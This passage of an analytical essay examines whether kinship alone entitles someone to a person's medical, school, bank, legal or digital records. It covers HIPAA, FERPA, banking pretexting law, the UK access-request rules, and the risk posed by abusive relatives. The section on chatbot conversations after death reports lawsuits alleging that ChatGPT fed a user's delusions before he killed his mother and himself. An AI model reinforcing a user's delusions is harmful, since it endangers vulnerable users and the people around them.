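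Even so, kinship alone is not enough. A father whose parental rights a court has terminated could still prove with a DNA test that he is the child's biological father, but he no longer has the authority to make decisions about the child's care. The distinction between being a relative and being entitled to the record matters much less for parents of small children than for spouses, though. If a clinic had confirmed that a man was a nine-year-old's father and had seen no court order, it would usually be right to let him read the record.

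### Checking identity and authority separately

Before most disclosures, section 164.514(h) of the rule also requires a covered entity, such as a clinic, to verify both the identity of the person asking and their authority to have the information, unless it already knows these things. Dana's husband has proved his identity with his passport, but he has not shown that he has authority. Providing more identification or answering more questions correctly would not show it either.

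In this section, "authority" means any ground on which the rule lets a person have the information, not only a power to act in Dana's place. A public health official, for example, may have authority to see part of Dana's record without being able to make any decisions for her. For someone who claims to be her personal representative, the two meanings coincide, because the claim rests on the power to act for her.

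A clinic needs different evidence to check identity and authority. Dana's colleague might prove her identity with a driving licence and her authority with the document that Dana signed. The clinic then has to check that the document names the woman on the licence. An impostor might have a perfect photocopy of the document but be unable to show that she is the person it names. The husband can prove his identity but has no document showing that he has authority.

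When the rule requires a particular document for a disclosure, the clinic may rely on one that looks valid if doing so is reasonable in the circumstances. Staff don't have to investigate every signature, but they must read the document, because it may be limited to one treatment or may not have taken effect yet.

An automated phone line can't easily do any of this during a call. The check AWS describes for its clinic phone agent covers only the caller's identity, and a caller can't show a power of attorney over the phone. But when the colleague first brings in the document, clinic staff can read it, record her name and the limits of her power in Dana's file, and give her a login of her own. The agent then only has to establish that the caller is the colleague and look up what she may see. It should also have some way of detecting that Dana has revoked the document.

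The section exempts disclosures to relatives and friends involved in a patient's care, where a clinic can rely on its professional judgment. A nurse therefore doesn't have to demand papers from the man who has come to take Dana home.

### How far proof of a relationship can go

However much someone knows about Dana, basic probability limits how likely it is that they have authority. This matters even to a clinic that accepts that marriage is not the same as authority, because it might still hope that enough knowledge about Dana would make authority likely.

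Sort all the people who might be calling by their relationship to the patient, such as spouse, parent, sibling, friend or stranger, so that each caller belongs to exactly one group. Write *r* for a relationship and *facts* for the caller's correct answers. The chance that the caller has authority is then

P(authority | facts) = sum over all *r* of P(authority | *r* and facts) × P(*r* | facts)

Now assume that the correct answers are evidence of authority only because they are evidence of a relationship. In other words, among genuine spouses, those who know the patient's birthday are no more likely to have authority than those who have forgotten it, and the same is true within every other group. Then P(authority | *r* and facts) is simply P(authority | *r*), and the formula becomes

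P(authority | facts) = sum over all *r* of P(authority | *r*) × P(*r* | facts)

The probabilities P(*r* | facts) add up to 1, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of the values of P(authority | *r*) and can't exceed the largest of them. However many facts a caller recites, he is no more likely to have authority than someone in the relationship where authority is most common.

In the imaginary quiz for callers who claim to be a patient's spouse, 200 of the 1,000 callers were genuine, and 190 of those passed, along with 40 impostors. Suppose that 30% of the genuine spouses who ask for a record have authority and that no impostor does. (The 30% is invented, like the other figures.) Then 57 of the 190 genuine spouses who passed have authority, which is about 25% of the 230 callers who passed.

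| What the clinic has established | Chance that the caller is a genuine spouse | Chance that the caller has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Only that he claims to be the spouse | 20% | 6% |
| He passed the quiz, and a quarter of impostors hold the patient's data | 46% | 14% |
| He passed the quiz, and no impostor holds the data | 83% | 25% |
| He is certainly the spouse | 100% | 30% |

Passing the quiz raises the chance that a caller has authority from 6% to as much as 25%. But a clinic that gave the record to all 230 successful callers would be wrong about 173 of them. Of those, 40 are impostors and 133 are genuine spouses who have no authority. Better questions would not screen out these spouses, because they answer correctly and honestly. Even certified proof of marriage leaves the chance at 30%. To raise it further, the clinic has to look at something other than the relationship, such as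 a signed document or a surrogate law that applies to the patient.

The 30% limit assumes that genuine spouses with authority are no more likely to pass the clinic's test than those without it, and this can be false. A spouse who holds a power of attorney has often taken charge of the other's care, and may know details that other spouses don't. Suppose the clinic asks for the names and doses of the patient's medicines, and 95% of spouses with authority can answer but only 50% of those without it. Then 57 of the 60 genuine spouses with authority pass, and so do 70 of the 140 without it. If no impostor passes, 57 of the 127 successful callers have authority, or about 45%. Detailed knowledge can therefore be evidence of authority as well as of the relationship. But in this example, if the clinic treated everyone who passed as having authority, it would still be wrong more often than right. It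 would also turn away half of the spouses without authority, who might have had some other good reason to ask.

Facts about the authority itself are a clearer exception to the assumption. A caller who knows when Dana signed her power of attorney, who witnessed it and how its third clause is worded is much more likely to be her agent than a caller who knows her dog's name. Dana's husband could know all of this without being her agent, perhaps because the document is kept at home. But a clinic that holds a copy can check who it names as her agent.

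A relative who knows more about a person can also be less likely to have authority to see her record. Suppose Dana's first husband was abusive, monitored her phone and read her post. He would know more about her than most husbands know about their wives, but she would have had more reason than most wives to appoint somebody else to act for her.

The limit is informative only when the relationship categories describe how people are connected in ordinary life and leave out legal powers. If "court-appointed guardian" counted as a relationship, the highest value in the average would be close to 100%, which would make the limit meaningless.

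The limit can still be high. If nearly all parents of nine-year-olds have authority, the limit for a caller about a nine-year-old is close to 100%, and the clinic is mostly uncertain about whether the caller is a parent at all. The limit is much lower for a competent adult like Dana, because the law leaves her decisions to her until she appoints someone or loses the ability to make them. The limit also applies only to authority. When Dana's husband asks which medicine she takes tonight, he may have another ground for an answer because he is looking after her.

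## When relatives may be told things without formal authority

Hospital staff talk to patients' relatives every day without seeing a power of attorney. A nurse shows a man how to change his wife's dressing. A pharmacist hands a daughter her father's tablets and warns her not to let him drink alcohol while he's taking them. Both relatives learn something about a patient's health without proving their identity or authority.

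These conversations are lawful in the United States, and they are good evidence against premise 2, the claim that a relationship does not by itself entitle anyone to information. The nurse would not discuss the dressing with a passer-by. If the nurse tells the man about it because he is the patient's husband, marriage seems to have entitled him to hear it.

The HIPAA Privacy Rule lets the nurse talk to him because of his involvement in his wife's care, which depends on what he is doing for her as well as on who he is. Whether premise 2 holds depends on how much each factor matters.

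### Whom a clinic may tell, and how much

Paragraph (b) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *164.510 Uses and disclosures requiring an opportunity for the individual to agree* (2020) permits a clinic to share information with a patient's family members, other relatives, close personal friends and "any other person identified by the individual". The clinic may tell each of them only what is "directly relevant to such person's involvement" in her care or in paying for it. Ohio State University's *What about sharing PHI with a family member?* specifically mentions spouses, but the same limit applies to them as to a neighbour whom the patient has asked for help.

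Suppose a neighbour drives Dana to physiotherapy. The clinic may tell him when her appointments are and that she can't bend her knee to get into a low car, but not that she takes an antidepressant. If her brother is paying one of her bills, the clinic may explain the charges to him, and an itemised bill can reveal a good deal about the treatment, but the clinic may not discuss her other illnesses. The clinic can therefore tell two equally close relatives different things, and it may tell a relative less once Dana no longer needs his help.

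A clinic doesn't have to use this permission. Under HIPAA, it must generally give the record on request to a personal representative (someone with legal power to make the patient's health care decisions), but it can refuse to tell a helpful husband anything.

Kinship counts for more in a second part of the paragraph, on notification. A hospital may tell a family member, a personal representative or another person responsible for the patient's care where the patient is, how she is in general, or that she has died. The wording doesn't clearly require the family member to have helped her with anything. A brother who hasn't spoken to Dana for ten years could apparently be told that she is in intensive care, while a colleague who has lunch with her every day might not be.

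Paragraph (a) of the same section lets a hospital keep a directory of its patients. Unless a patient objects, the hospital may tell anyone who asks for her by name, even a stranger, where she is in the building and her general condition. Someone calling about Dana needs to know only her name, which serves only to identify her. The hospital may answer him because it has told her about the directory and given her the chance to opt out.

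### The patient's chance to object

When the patient is available and able to make her own decisions, a clinic may proceed under paragraph (b) if she agrees, if it gives her an opportunity to object and she doesn't, or if it can reasonably infer from the circumstances that she has no objection. The Code of Federal Regulations allows both the question and the answer to be spoken, so none of this needs paperwork.

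For example, a surgeon might ask Dana whether her husband can stay while they discuss her operation. If she has brought him into the consulting room and is already repeating the surgeon's questions to him, the surgeon may be able to infer that she agrees without asking. That inference covers the conversation in the room, but it would be much harder to infer that she wants him to have her test results by phone next month.

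If Dana says no, the clinic may not tell her husband under this paragraph, even if he does all her nursing and the doctor thinks she is being unwise. Her refusal is the clearest evidence for premise 2 in this part of the rule, because it changes neither the marriage nor his share of the work.

When the patient isn't there, or a clinic can't practicably ask her because she is incapacitated or there is an emergency, staff must use professional judgment to decide whether telling the relative is in her best interests. They may disclose only what bears directly on the relative's part in her care or payment, or what is needed for notification. They may also draw on their experience of common practice to let someone collect a patient's filled prescriptions, medical supplies or X-rays. For example, a pharmacist may give a daughter her father's tablets because people commonly send their children to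 the pharmacy.

After a patient dies, a clinic may tell relatives and friends who were involved in her care what is relevant to that involvement, unless it knows she had expressed a wish against this. If Dana's husband nursed her through her last illness, her doctor could explain to him why she deteriorated so quickly. But unlike the executor of her estate, he has no right to the information, so the doctor may decline to share it.

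### Callers who do not have to prove who they are

Suppose a man phones the ward, says he is Dana's brother and asks how she is. HHS stated in 2008 that HIPAA doesn't require proof of identity from a caller who says he is the patient's relative or friend, or that he is involved in her care or in paying for it. Providers may set their own rules for verifying callers, and in its guidance for patients, HHS (2008) suggests that patients ask what those rules are.

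HHS expects more if the person is neither a relative nor a friend. The provider must then be reasonably sure that the patient asked this person to be involved. So the requirement is less strict for someone who says he is the patient's brother, though anybody can say that, and the critic of premise 2 is right that the law gives kinship some weight. Patients usually want their brothers to know how they are, so staff can presume this until something suggests otherwise.

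HHS's *May a health plan disclose protected health information to a person* gives examples of what can count as reasonable assurance when someone phones a health insurer on a patient's behalf. A daughter helping her elderly, hospitalized mother sort out a claim needs no document. A human resources employee can have the patient on the line, or hand her the phone so that she can confirm he is helping her. A congressional office can fax the patient's letter asking for its help.

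In the fourth example, knowing facts about a person does serve as evidence of permission. An official from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, may contact a patient's drug plan to help with her benefits. The plan may talk to him if his knowledge of her and her concerns satisfies it that she asked for his help. The useful facts are about the problem she wants solved, such as which prescription the plan refused last Tuesday and what she was told when she complained. She probably told him these things to get his help, whereas his knowing her birthday would not suggest that she had asked for it. Someone who had read her post could pass the same test, so this evidence is still weaker than hearing from her directly.

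It may seem odd that the same rule requires a clinic to verify identity and authority before most disclosures and yet lets a nurse take a caller's word. The difference makes sense because a narrow answer does less damage if the caller is lying. Let *p* be the chance that the caller is who he says he is, *B* the good that an answer does if he is, and *L* the harm it does if he isn't. On average, answering does more good than harm when

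*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is the same as *p* > *L* ÷ (*B* + *L*)

Suppose that telling a genuine husband which tablet his wife takes tonight does 10 units of good, because she may otherwise miss a dose, and that telling an impostor does 2 units of harm. The nurse should answer if the chance that the caller is genuine is above 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. If sending the full record would also do 10 units of good with a genuine husband but 90 units of harm with an impostor, the threshold is 90%. In the imaginary clinic, 20% of callers claiming to be spouses were genuine, so a nurse could answer the question about the tablet without a quiz. Passing the quiz raised the chance to 83% at best, which is too low to justify sending the record.

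These numbers are invented, and the harm of a narrow answer varies a lot. The name of one drug can reveal that a patient has HIV, though a nurse can sometimes avoid naming it by saying "the white one, with food, at nine". A caller could also learn most of the record by asking a different small question every evening and reaching a different nurse each time, unless staff note what they have already told him.

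### What the November 2026 rule changes for families

The amendments that HHS published on 19 November 2026 seem to help families mostly indirectly. Pennic reports that a clinic will have 15 days instead of 30 to answer a patient's request for her own record. A personal representative such as Dana's colleague should benefit from the same deadline.

The amendments also limit identity checks. A clinic may not impose a check that impedes access to records when a less burdensome one is practicable, according to the investor newsletter *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026). If the clinic could verify the colleague through a secure login, it would have trouble justifying requiring her to come to the front desk. This change affects how people prove who they are and gives a husband without authority no new claim to the record.

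Gayed describes another change as the most important for insurers. To coordinate an individual patient's care, clinics and health plans will be able to disclose information to social services agencies, community organisations and home-based care providers without the patient's authorisation. So a clinic could brief the agency that sends a paid carer to Dana's father each morning. A daughter who does the same work unpaid is not an agency, so what the clinic may tell her still depends on the provisions for relatives.

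HHS's original proposal, from January 2021, would have changed those provisions too. It would have required only a good-faith belief about the patient's best interests, instead of the professional judgment the current text requires. A receptionist with no clinical training can form such a belief, so the change would have made it easier for ordinary staff to talk to families. HHS still had this aim in 2026. Paubox's *HHS regulatory agenda sets 2026 timeline for HIPAA updates* reported that the planned rule would allow greater involvement of families and caregivers in emergencies.

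It is less clear whether the good-faith standard survived into the final rule. The lists of main changes by Pennic and Gayed mention neither the standard nor relatives. Gayed's list uses "good faith" only for the effort clinics had to make to collect signatures for their privacy notices, a requirement HHS has now abolished. Both lists are short, so the omission is only weak evidence that HHS dropped the standard. A clinic that wants to rely on good faith should first check that the standard appears in the published rule, which GAO cites as 91 Fed. Reg. 74848. Professional judgment remains the test at least until the amendments take effect in January.

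### What happens when a clinic is stricter than the law

Because the permission to talk to relatives is optional, a cautious clinic could decide to speak only to people with formal authority. For most patients, it would then have no appointed agent to talk to. Yadav, Gabler and colleagues (2017), in *Approximately One in Three US Adults Completes Any Type of Advance Directive for End-of-Life Care*, combined 150 studies of almost 800,000 people and found that about 37% had completed an advance directive. Advance directives include living wills, which record a person's wishes about treatment and need not appoint anyone, so the share who had named a health-care agent can't have been higher than 37%. The studies appeared between 2011 and 2016, and the figure may have changed.

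The clinic could ask every patient to set up *proxy access*, which gives a relative a separate login to the patient's online portal. Few families seem to use it, even when the patient has dementia. Gleason, Wu and colleagues (2023) followed 3,170 patients with dementia at one academic health system in *Use of the Patient Portal Among Older Adults with Diagnosed Dementia and Their Care Partners*. About 71% were registered for the portal, but only about 10% had a relative or other care partner registered for shared access.

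Gleason and colleagues read a sample of 970 portal message threads and concluded that care partners had written 63% of them, nearly always while logged in as the patient.

Some hospital staff encourage patients to share their portal passwords with relatives. For *Security and Privacy Risks Associated With Adult Patient Portal Accounts in US Hospitals*, Latulipe, Mazumder and colleagues (2020) telephoned 102 hospitals and asked how someone could help an adult relative with the portal. About two-thirds of the hospitals offered proxy accounts for this purpose, yet 45% of the staff who were asked about password sharing endorsed it. Only 19% of the hospitals with proxy accounts let patients limit what the proxy could see.

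Sharing a password defeats the rule's controls. A daughter who logs in as her father to check the time of an appointment can also read about his 1998 prostate surgery. The hospital's log attributes her access to him, and an AI assistant inside the portal would address her as him. To end her access later, he has to change his password, which he may not be able to do without her help if he has dementia.

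Neither study shows that strict rules caused the password sharing. A daughter who already has the password has little reason to fill in even a short form. But the numbers undermine the idea that refusing to talk to relatives keeps information from them. A clinic that tells the daughter "I can only speak to the patient" may lead her to log in as the patient instead, and the clinic then can't limit what she sees.

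### Danger from people close to the patient

Some of the people most able to hurt a patient are genuine relatives. The case for talking to relatives has so far assumed that they mean well, and the calculation about the tablet counted only the harm an impostor could do.

Levy and Schneier (2020), in *Privacy Threats in Intimate Relationships*, argue that many ordinary protections fail against family members, partners, close friends and caregivers. These people know the answers to a person's security questions, can pick up her phone, and may have enough power over her to make her hand over a password. Security designers usually imagine a distant attacker and a user who can freely decide what to share, but a wife who depends on her husband for money and transport may not have that freedom.

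Interviews with survivors of abuse support this. In *A Stalker's Paradise*, Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018) interviewed 89 people, both survivors and professionals who work with them. Many of the attacks they heard about needed no technical skill. The abuser often just logged in to the victim's account through the ordinary login page. In *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020) analysed five online forums where people discussed how to monitor a partner. In three of them the discussions were about infidelity. A man who suspects his wife of infidelity might want to know whether she has been tested for a sexually transmitted infection, and he could phone her clinic, sound worried and give every detail correctly.

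Both studies show that the same closeness that makes a relative useful to a patient also gives an abusive relative opportunities to harm them. Neither study measured how often abusers get information from clinics.

The rule's main safeguard is the patient's chance to object, and coercion can weaken it. If a doctor asks Dana in front of her husband whether he may hear her results, she will probably say yes if she is afraid of him. If she says nothing, the doctor may wrongly infer that she doesn't mind. Asking her alone is safer and takes only a minute. The rules for notification and directories can also endanger a patient by allowing a hospital to reveal where she is, such as by confirming to her husband that she is on the third floor. A woman who has fled her husband may need to hide her location more than her medical condition.

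Staff are supposed to use professional judgment to catch such cases when the patient is absent. A nurse who has seen old bruises, or who notices that a caller is more interested in who visited Dana than in how she feels, can decline to answer. But a nurse who has never met the couple has much less information to judge by, and abusers can be charming on the phone. A strict clinic would avoid some of these mistakes, but only where the abuser doesn't already have the password.

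### When a clinic may refuse someone with authority

An abuser can also hold formal authority. A patient may have signed a power of attorney under pressure, or appointed her son years before he began taking her money. If formal authority alone entitled someone to her record, the clinic would have to give it to the abuser.

HIPAA makes an exception in section 164.502(g)(5) that overrides contrary state law. A clinic may choose not to treat someone as a patient's personal representative if two conditions hold. First, it must reasonably believe that the person has subjected or may subject the patient to domestic violence, abuse or neglect, or that treating the person as her representative could endanger her. Second, it must decide, using professional judgment, that giving the person this role is not in her best interests. Accountable's *45 CFR 164.510 Explained*, a guide from a compliance company,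 gives suspected abuse as the typical case.

The clinic needs a reasonable belief, not a conviction or a court order. Suppose Dana's former colleague, who holds a valid power of attorney, moves in with her after Dana has a stroke, and Dana then arrives at two appointments dehydrated and afraid to speak. The clinic could refuse the colleague's next request for the record, even though the power of attorney would remain in force under state law until Dana, if she is able, or a court ended it. In the meantime, the clinic would have to work out who else could make decisions for Dana.

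The exception can also do harm, because staff can be wrong. Dehydration after a stroke can come from difficulty swallowing, and a clinic that shuts out a devoted carer on a mistaken suspicion leaves the patient with nobody informed enough to look after her. The second condition gives some protection, because it makes the clinic consider how refusal would affect the patient as well as whether its suspicion is reasonable.

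Authority is therefore much stronger evidence of entitlement than marriage is, but it isn't conclusive either. A keeper who has checked the document still has to watch for signs that the person holding it is a danger.

### The husband's two requests

Dana's husband has brought her home from surgery, and he phones to ask which medicine she takes tonight. He is a family member caring for her, and his question is directly relevant to that care. If Dana is awake, it is simplest to ask him to put her on the line, as the insurer could with the human resources employee. She can say "yes, tell him", or take the answer herself.

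If she is too drowsy to be asked, the nurse has to judge whether answering him is in her interests. It almost certainly is, since a missed or doubled dose could harm her within hours. The nurse may tell him the medicine, the dose, the time, and which side effects he should call for help about. He doesn't need to know what the surgeon found, unless it affects how he looks after her tonight.

If Dana had told the ward before she left not to tell her husband anything, her objection would stand even though he is the one at her bedside. The nurse could ask to speak to Dana, and could tell him when a drowsy patient needs an ambulance, because that is general advice and discloses nothing from her record. If the nurse had also seen signs that Dana was afraid of him, reaching her privately would matter more than answering his question.

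The husband's request for his wife's full record fails because the record includes information that isn't directly relevant to his caring for her tonight, such as a miscarriage in her twenties or what she told a psychiatrist about their marriage. This is true however kind he is. If he says he needs the record to look after her, the nurse can ask what he is trying to do and tell him what he needs to know for that.

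## The same distinction in schools, banks, law offices and estates

HIPAA doesn't give Dana's husband her full record, but it is one country's rule about information that people guard more closely than most. Premise 2 might describe only a quirk of American health law. If so, relatives should find it easier to get confidential information from a college, a bank or a law office.

### Schools and colleges

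The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers US schools and colleges that receive federal education money. While a child is at school, her parents have the right to see her records. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) defines a parent as a natural parent, a guardian, or someone acting as a parent when there is neither. A school must give full rights to either parent, even after a divorce, unless it has evidence of a court order, law or binding agreement that specifically revokes them. For a nine-year-old, a birth certificate is therefore nearly enough to establish a parent's right to see the records. This makes FERPA a harder case for premise 2 than health law, where a parent's access depends on the power to make decisions.

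According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Who is an eligible student?*, the right passes to the child when she turns 18 or attends a college at any age. Suppose Dana turns 18 on a Tuesday in her last year of school. Her mother can insist on seeing her grades on Monday but needs Dana's consent on Wednesday, even though she is still Dana's mother and still knows the name of every teacher.

A 16-year-old who takes a chemistry course at a local college while still in high school holds the rights over the college's records, while her parents keep theirs over the high school's. Her father may then be entitled to her history grade but not her chemistry grade. (If the college sends the chemistry grade to the high school, he can read it there.)

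Colleges may still tell parents some things without the student's consent. The U.S. Department of Education's *Must postsecondary institutions provide a parent with access* explains that a college may disclose a student's records to her parents if she is a dependant for tax purposes, or in a health or safety emergency involving her. It may also tell the parents of a student under 21 that she has broken its rules on alcohol or drugs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the rights of students?* (2022) confirms that these permissions still apply after rights transfer to the student.

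A college can choose whether to release a dependent student's records to a parent. Lamar State College Orange does so at its own discretion and asks for a copy of the filed tax return first, according to its *Understanding FERPA*. Pace University's *FERPA Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) states that if either parent claims the student as a dependent, either may have access, regardless of custody. A father who hasn't spoken to his daughter in years could therefore read her transcript if her mother claimed her.

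That father's only contribution is being her father, so kinship counts for something. Money without parenthood wouldn't have been enough. PCCUA's *Parents’ Rights Under FERPA*, from a community college in Arkansas, describes a student's spouse as an "unrelated third party" with no rights under FERPA, even if he supports her. The exception requires a parent, a dependent student and a college willing to share the records, which is consistent with the words "by itself" in premise 2. If Dana's husband paid for her evening degree, he couldn't see her marks without her consent, whereas a hospital may explain a bill to him if he is paying it.

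### Banks

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 is the main US law on financial privacy. According to a summary by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, a bank must notify a customer and let her opt out before it discloses her financial information to an unaffiliated third party. The exceptions include people with a legal or beneficial interest relating to the customer and people who act as her fiduciary or representative, but not spouses as such. Dana's husband can read the statements for their joint account because he owns it with her. To see statements for her own savings account, he would need her permission or a document such as a power of attorney over her finances.

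Another part of the act restricts the person who asks. The U.S. Code's *Title 15* forbids anyone to obtain a bank's information about another person by lying to the bank's staff or to a customer, or by giving the staff a document he knows to be forged or stolen. A customer's authorised representative counts as a customer, so lying to Dana's agent to get the information is also illegal. It is also illegal to ask an investigator to get the information while knowing that he will lie. An intentional offender faces a fine, up to five years in prison, or both, with up to ten years in prison in aggravated cases.

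If the stranger who bought Dana's data phones her bank, claims to be her husband, and gives her real birth date, address and mother's maiden name, only his claim to be her husband is false. The statute has no exception for liars who get the other details right, and a court would have little reason to create one, since accurate details make this kind of lie believable. The real husband would break the same law if he claimed to be Dana.

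None of the statute's exceptions covers relatives as such. They cover police officers, banks testing their own security and insurers investigating fraud, among others. The closest to a family exception allows a licensed private investigator to obtain information reasonably needed to collect overdue child support, but only if a court authorises it.

If the husband gives his own name and asks for Dana's balance, he breaks no law, and the bank can refuse. So the ban protects the bank's attempt to find out who is asking, but doesn't determine who is entitled to the information. Because it covers lies to an "officer, employee, or agent" of the bank, a court might have to decide whether it also covers lies to the software on an automated phone line.

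### Lawyers

Most states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 1.6 forbids lawyers from revealing information relating to a client's case unless the client gives informed consent, the work itself implies permission, or a listed exception applies, such as preventing reasonably certain death or serious injury. The duty covers information from any source, even a public court file. Dana's lawyer can't confirm to her brother that she is getting divorced just because he shows that he already knows.

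The listed exceptions don't mention relatives. If Dana asks her brother to witness a document, her lawyer may tell him where to come and what to sign, because her request implies permission to share that much. If her mother pays the legal fees, Rule 1.8 still requires the lawyer to keep Dana's information confidential from her mother.

Under Rule 1.14, a lawyer whose client has a diminished ability to make decisions must keep up a normal relationship with the client as far as reasonably possible. The client may want her family in the room, but the lawyer must still look to her for decisions. If a court has appointed a guardian, the lawyer ordinarily looks to the guardian instead and may have to share what the guardian needs to decide. The lawyer should still communicate with the client where possible.

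The case is harder when a confused client has no guardian and, for example, her nephew is emptying her bank account. If she can't protect herself and is at risk of substantial harm, the lawyer may consult people who can help, including relatives, but may reveal only what is reasonably necessary to protect her. Under the commentary on the rule, the lawyer should first consider whether the person consulted is likely to act against the client. A lawyer who phoned the nephew because he was her closest relative would alert the person taking her money.

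Drawing on her practice as an estate lawyer in Alabama, McInerney writes in *Privacy, Consent, and Data Security* that privacy law and professional ethics generally leave sensitive information under the person's own control or let someone with legal authority decide.

### Email and other accounts after death

A lawyer's duty of confidentiality continues after the client dies. Online accounts raise a similar problem, because a dead user can no longer say who may read her messages. The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015) is a model law for this, and most US states have adopted a version of it. It covers executors, administrators, court-appointed conservators, agents under a power of attorney, and trustees, but not relatives or friends who hold none of these positions.

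The act ranks the evidence of what the user wanted:

1. a choice she made in the provider's *online tool*, a setting in which she can name someone to receive her data or forbid disclosure
2. her directions in a will, trust, power of attorney or other record
3. the provider's terms of service.

If the terms don't address access either, the act's default rules apply. A choice made in the online tool overrides the will only if the user could change that choice at any time. The Commission reasons that a choice about a particular account is the clearest evidence of what she wanted for that account.

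If Dana named a friend in her email provider's tool, but her will says that her executor, a cousin, may read all her email, the friend gets the email. If she had used no tool and her will didn't mention email, the cousin would by default get only a *catalogue*, which lists whom she wrote to and when. He could see that she had emailed a fertility clinic on 3 May but couldn't read the message. Dana's husband would get neither the messages nor the catalogue under the act unless she had chosen him or he held one of the legal positions.

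If a user consented in her will to the disclosure of her messages, her executor must send the provider a written request, the death certificate, proof of appointment and a copy of the will to read them. The provider may also ask for a username or other evidence linking the account to her. Knowing her username helps identify the account, but the other documents establish the executor's right to read it.

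*What Could Happen To Your Apple Account After You Die?* (Hamilton, 2026) describes one such tool, Apple's Legacy Contact. According to an essay on veda.ng, Apple generates an access key for the person the user has chosen. That person must present the key along with the user's death certificate. The key is a secret that Apple issues, and the certificate shows that it can now be used.

The essay also recounts the case of John Ajemian, who died in 2006 without a will. His siblings, as personal representatives of his estate, asked Yahoo for his email, and Yahoo refused, citing a federal law on stored communications. In 2017 the highest court in Massachusetts held that the law allowed but did not require Yahoo to disclose the email if the representatives consented for him. The court let them give the consent that would normally come from the user under the model act, but their claim still depended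 on their appointment as his representatives.

### Conversations with a chatbot after death

The veda.ng essay found no published procedure at OpenAI or Anthropic for a dead user's account. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* says that OpenAI accepts requests from legally authorised representatives and may ask them to document their authority. But those requests are for keeping someone's personal information out of ChatGPT's answers, and don't cover reading the person's conversations.

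OpenAI does let living adults choose someone for a narrower purpose. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option to nominate a person whom OpenAI may alert in a crisis. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the alert mentions that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way but includes no transcripts. A man who nominates his mother has agreed that she may learn he is in danger, which gives little reason to infer that she may read everything he wrote once he is dead.

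It is uncertain how the model act would treat chatbot conversations. An executor needs the user's consent or a court's direction to see them if they count as the content of electronic communications, but can ordinarily have them as another kind of digital record unless the user prohibited it. The veda.ng essay assumes they count as the content of electronic communications. However, the Commission's comments describe such communications as passing "between private parties", and a person's conversation with a program may not fit that description.

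In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Both estates have sued, alleging that the chatbot fed his delusions. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in a California state court (Courthouse News, *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, 2025). According to that suit, OpenAI declined to give Adams's estate the full chats (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, 2025), citing a separate confidentiality agreement (Dataconomy, *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother and kill himself*, 2025).

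The bank's authority covers Adams's affairs. Adams had no right to read the account of her adult son, Soelberg, even as his mother, so that authority doesn't entitle the bank to read it. The bank's better argument is that the chats are evidence, since a court can order a party to a lawsuit to produce relevant records. This argument doesn't depend on kinship with Soelberg or authority to act for him.

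Emily Lyons, who represents Soelberg's own estate, is better placed to get his chats under the model act, although she might still need to show that he consented or get a court to direct disclosure. She sued in federal court, and The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that on 13 April 2026 a judge refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the case. Her law firm, Hagens Berman, lists the case as active, and its timeline shows no ruling on access to the chats.

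OpenAI has relied on a dead user's conversations in court. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's defence that a "full reading of his chat history" shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. A company that uses a chat history this way will find it hard to argue that confidentiality should keep the same history from the other side. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), the parents sue both individually and as "successors-in-interest", a legal status that lets them pursue claims their son would have had.

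Some requests on behalf of the dead have nothing to do with inheritance. Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that Laura Reiley, whose daughter died by suicide in 2025, has urged OpenAI to give researchers access to dead users' conversations. The researchers would be neither relatives nor executors, so the case for giving them access would have to rest on what they might learn about preventing other deaths.

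### A daughter at a British building society

In the United Kingdom, people can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal information it holds about them. Someone else can make the request for them but must provide evidence of being entitled to do so, according to *How do we recognise a subject access request (SAR)?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

The guidance gives an example that closely matches premise 2. An elderly woman visits her building society every week to withdraw money, and for several years her daughter has always come with her. The daughter, also a customer, asks for her mother's information and explains that her mother doesn't understand data protection. The staff know the daughter and something of the relationship, but they still need more formal authority. A signed letter from the mother would be enough.

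The ICO says that extra details, such as the mother's address and account number, "may help to show that the request is valid". These details support the evidence of authority, but the organisation can't comply without that evidence. It should still reply and explain why. If it has the signed letter but fears that the mother doesn't realise how much information it would disclose, it can contact her first.

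A power of attorney can replace the letter. The ICO considers it reasonable to accept one that covers property and affairs, but that kind would not be enough under HIPAA.

The ICO treats the right to a child's information as the child's own, even when a parent exercises it. A child who is mature enough can request the information alone. For a younger child, an organisation will usually let a parent make the request, but must consider any court orders, allegations of abuse and the child's views. Ireland's Data Protection Commission likewise says legal guardians have no "automatic entitlement" to a child's data.

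Organisations haven't always checked carefully whether a requester is entitled to the data. HSF Kramer's *A recent test DSAR has demonstrated companies' differing approaches to DSAR compliance* (2019) discusses a test in which a man used data subject access requests to get his fiancée's data from companies. The law firm points out that someone who makes a request on another person's behalf is responsible for proving that they are entitled to do so.

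### How the fields compare

| Field | What usually gives entitlement | What kinship adds | Usual proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| US schools and colleges | Being a minor pupil's parent, then being the student | A college may tell parents of a tax dependant | Proof of parenthood; a tax return |
| US banks | Owning the account or representing the owner | Nothing by itself | Account records; a power of attorney |
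| US lawyers | Being the client, or the client's consent | A possible role in protecting a client at risk | The client's instructions; a guardian's court order |
| US digital accounts after death | The user's choice, or a legal position in the estate | Nothing by itself | A death certificate, with proof of appointment or choice |
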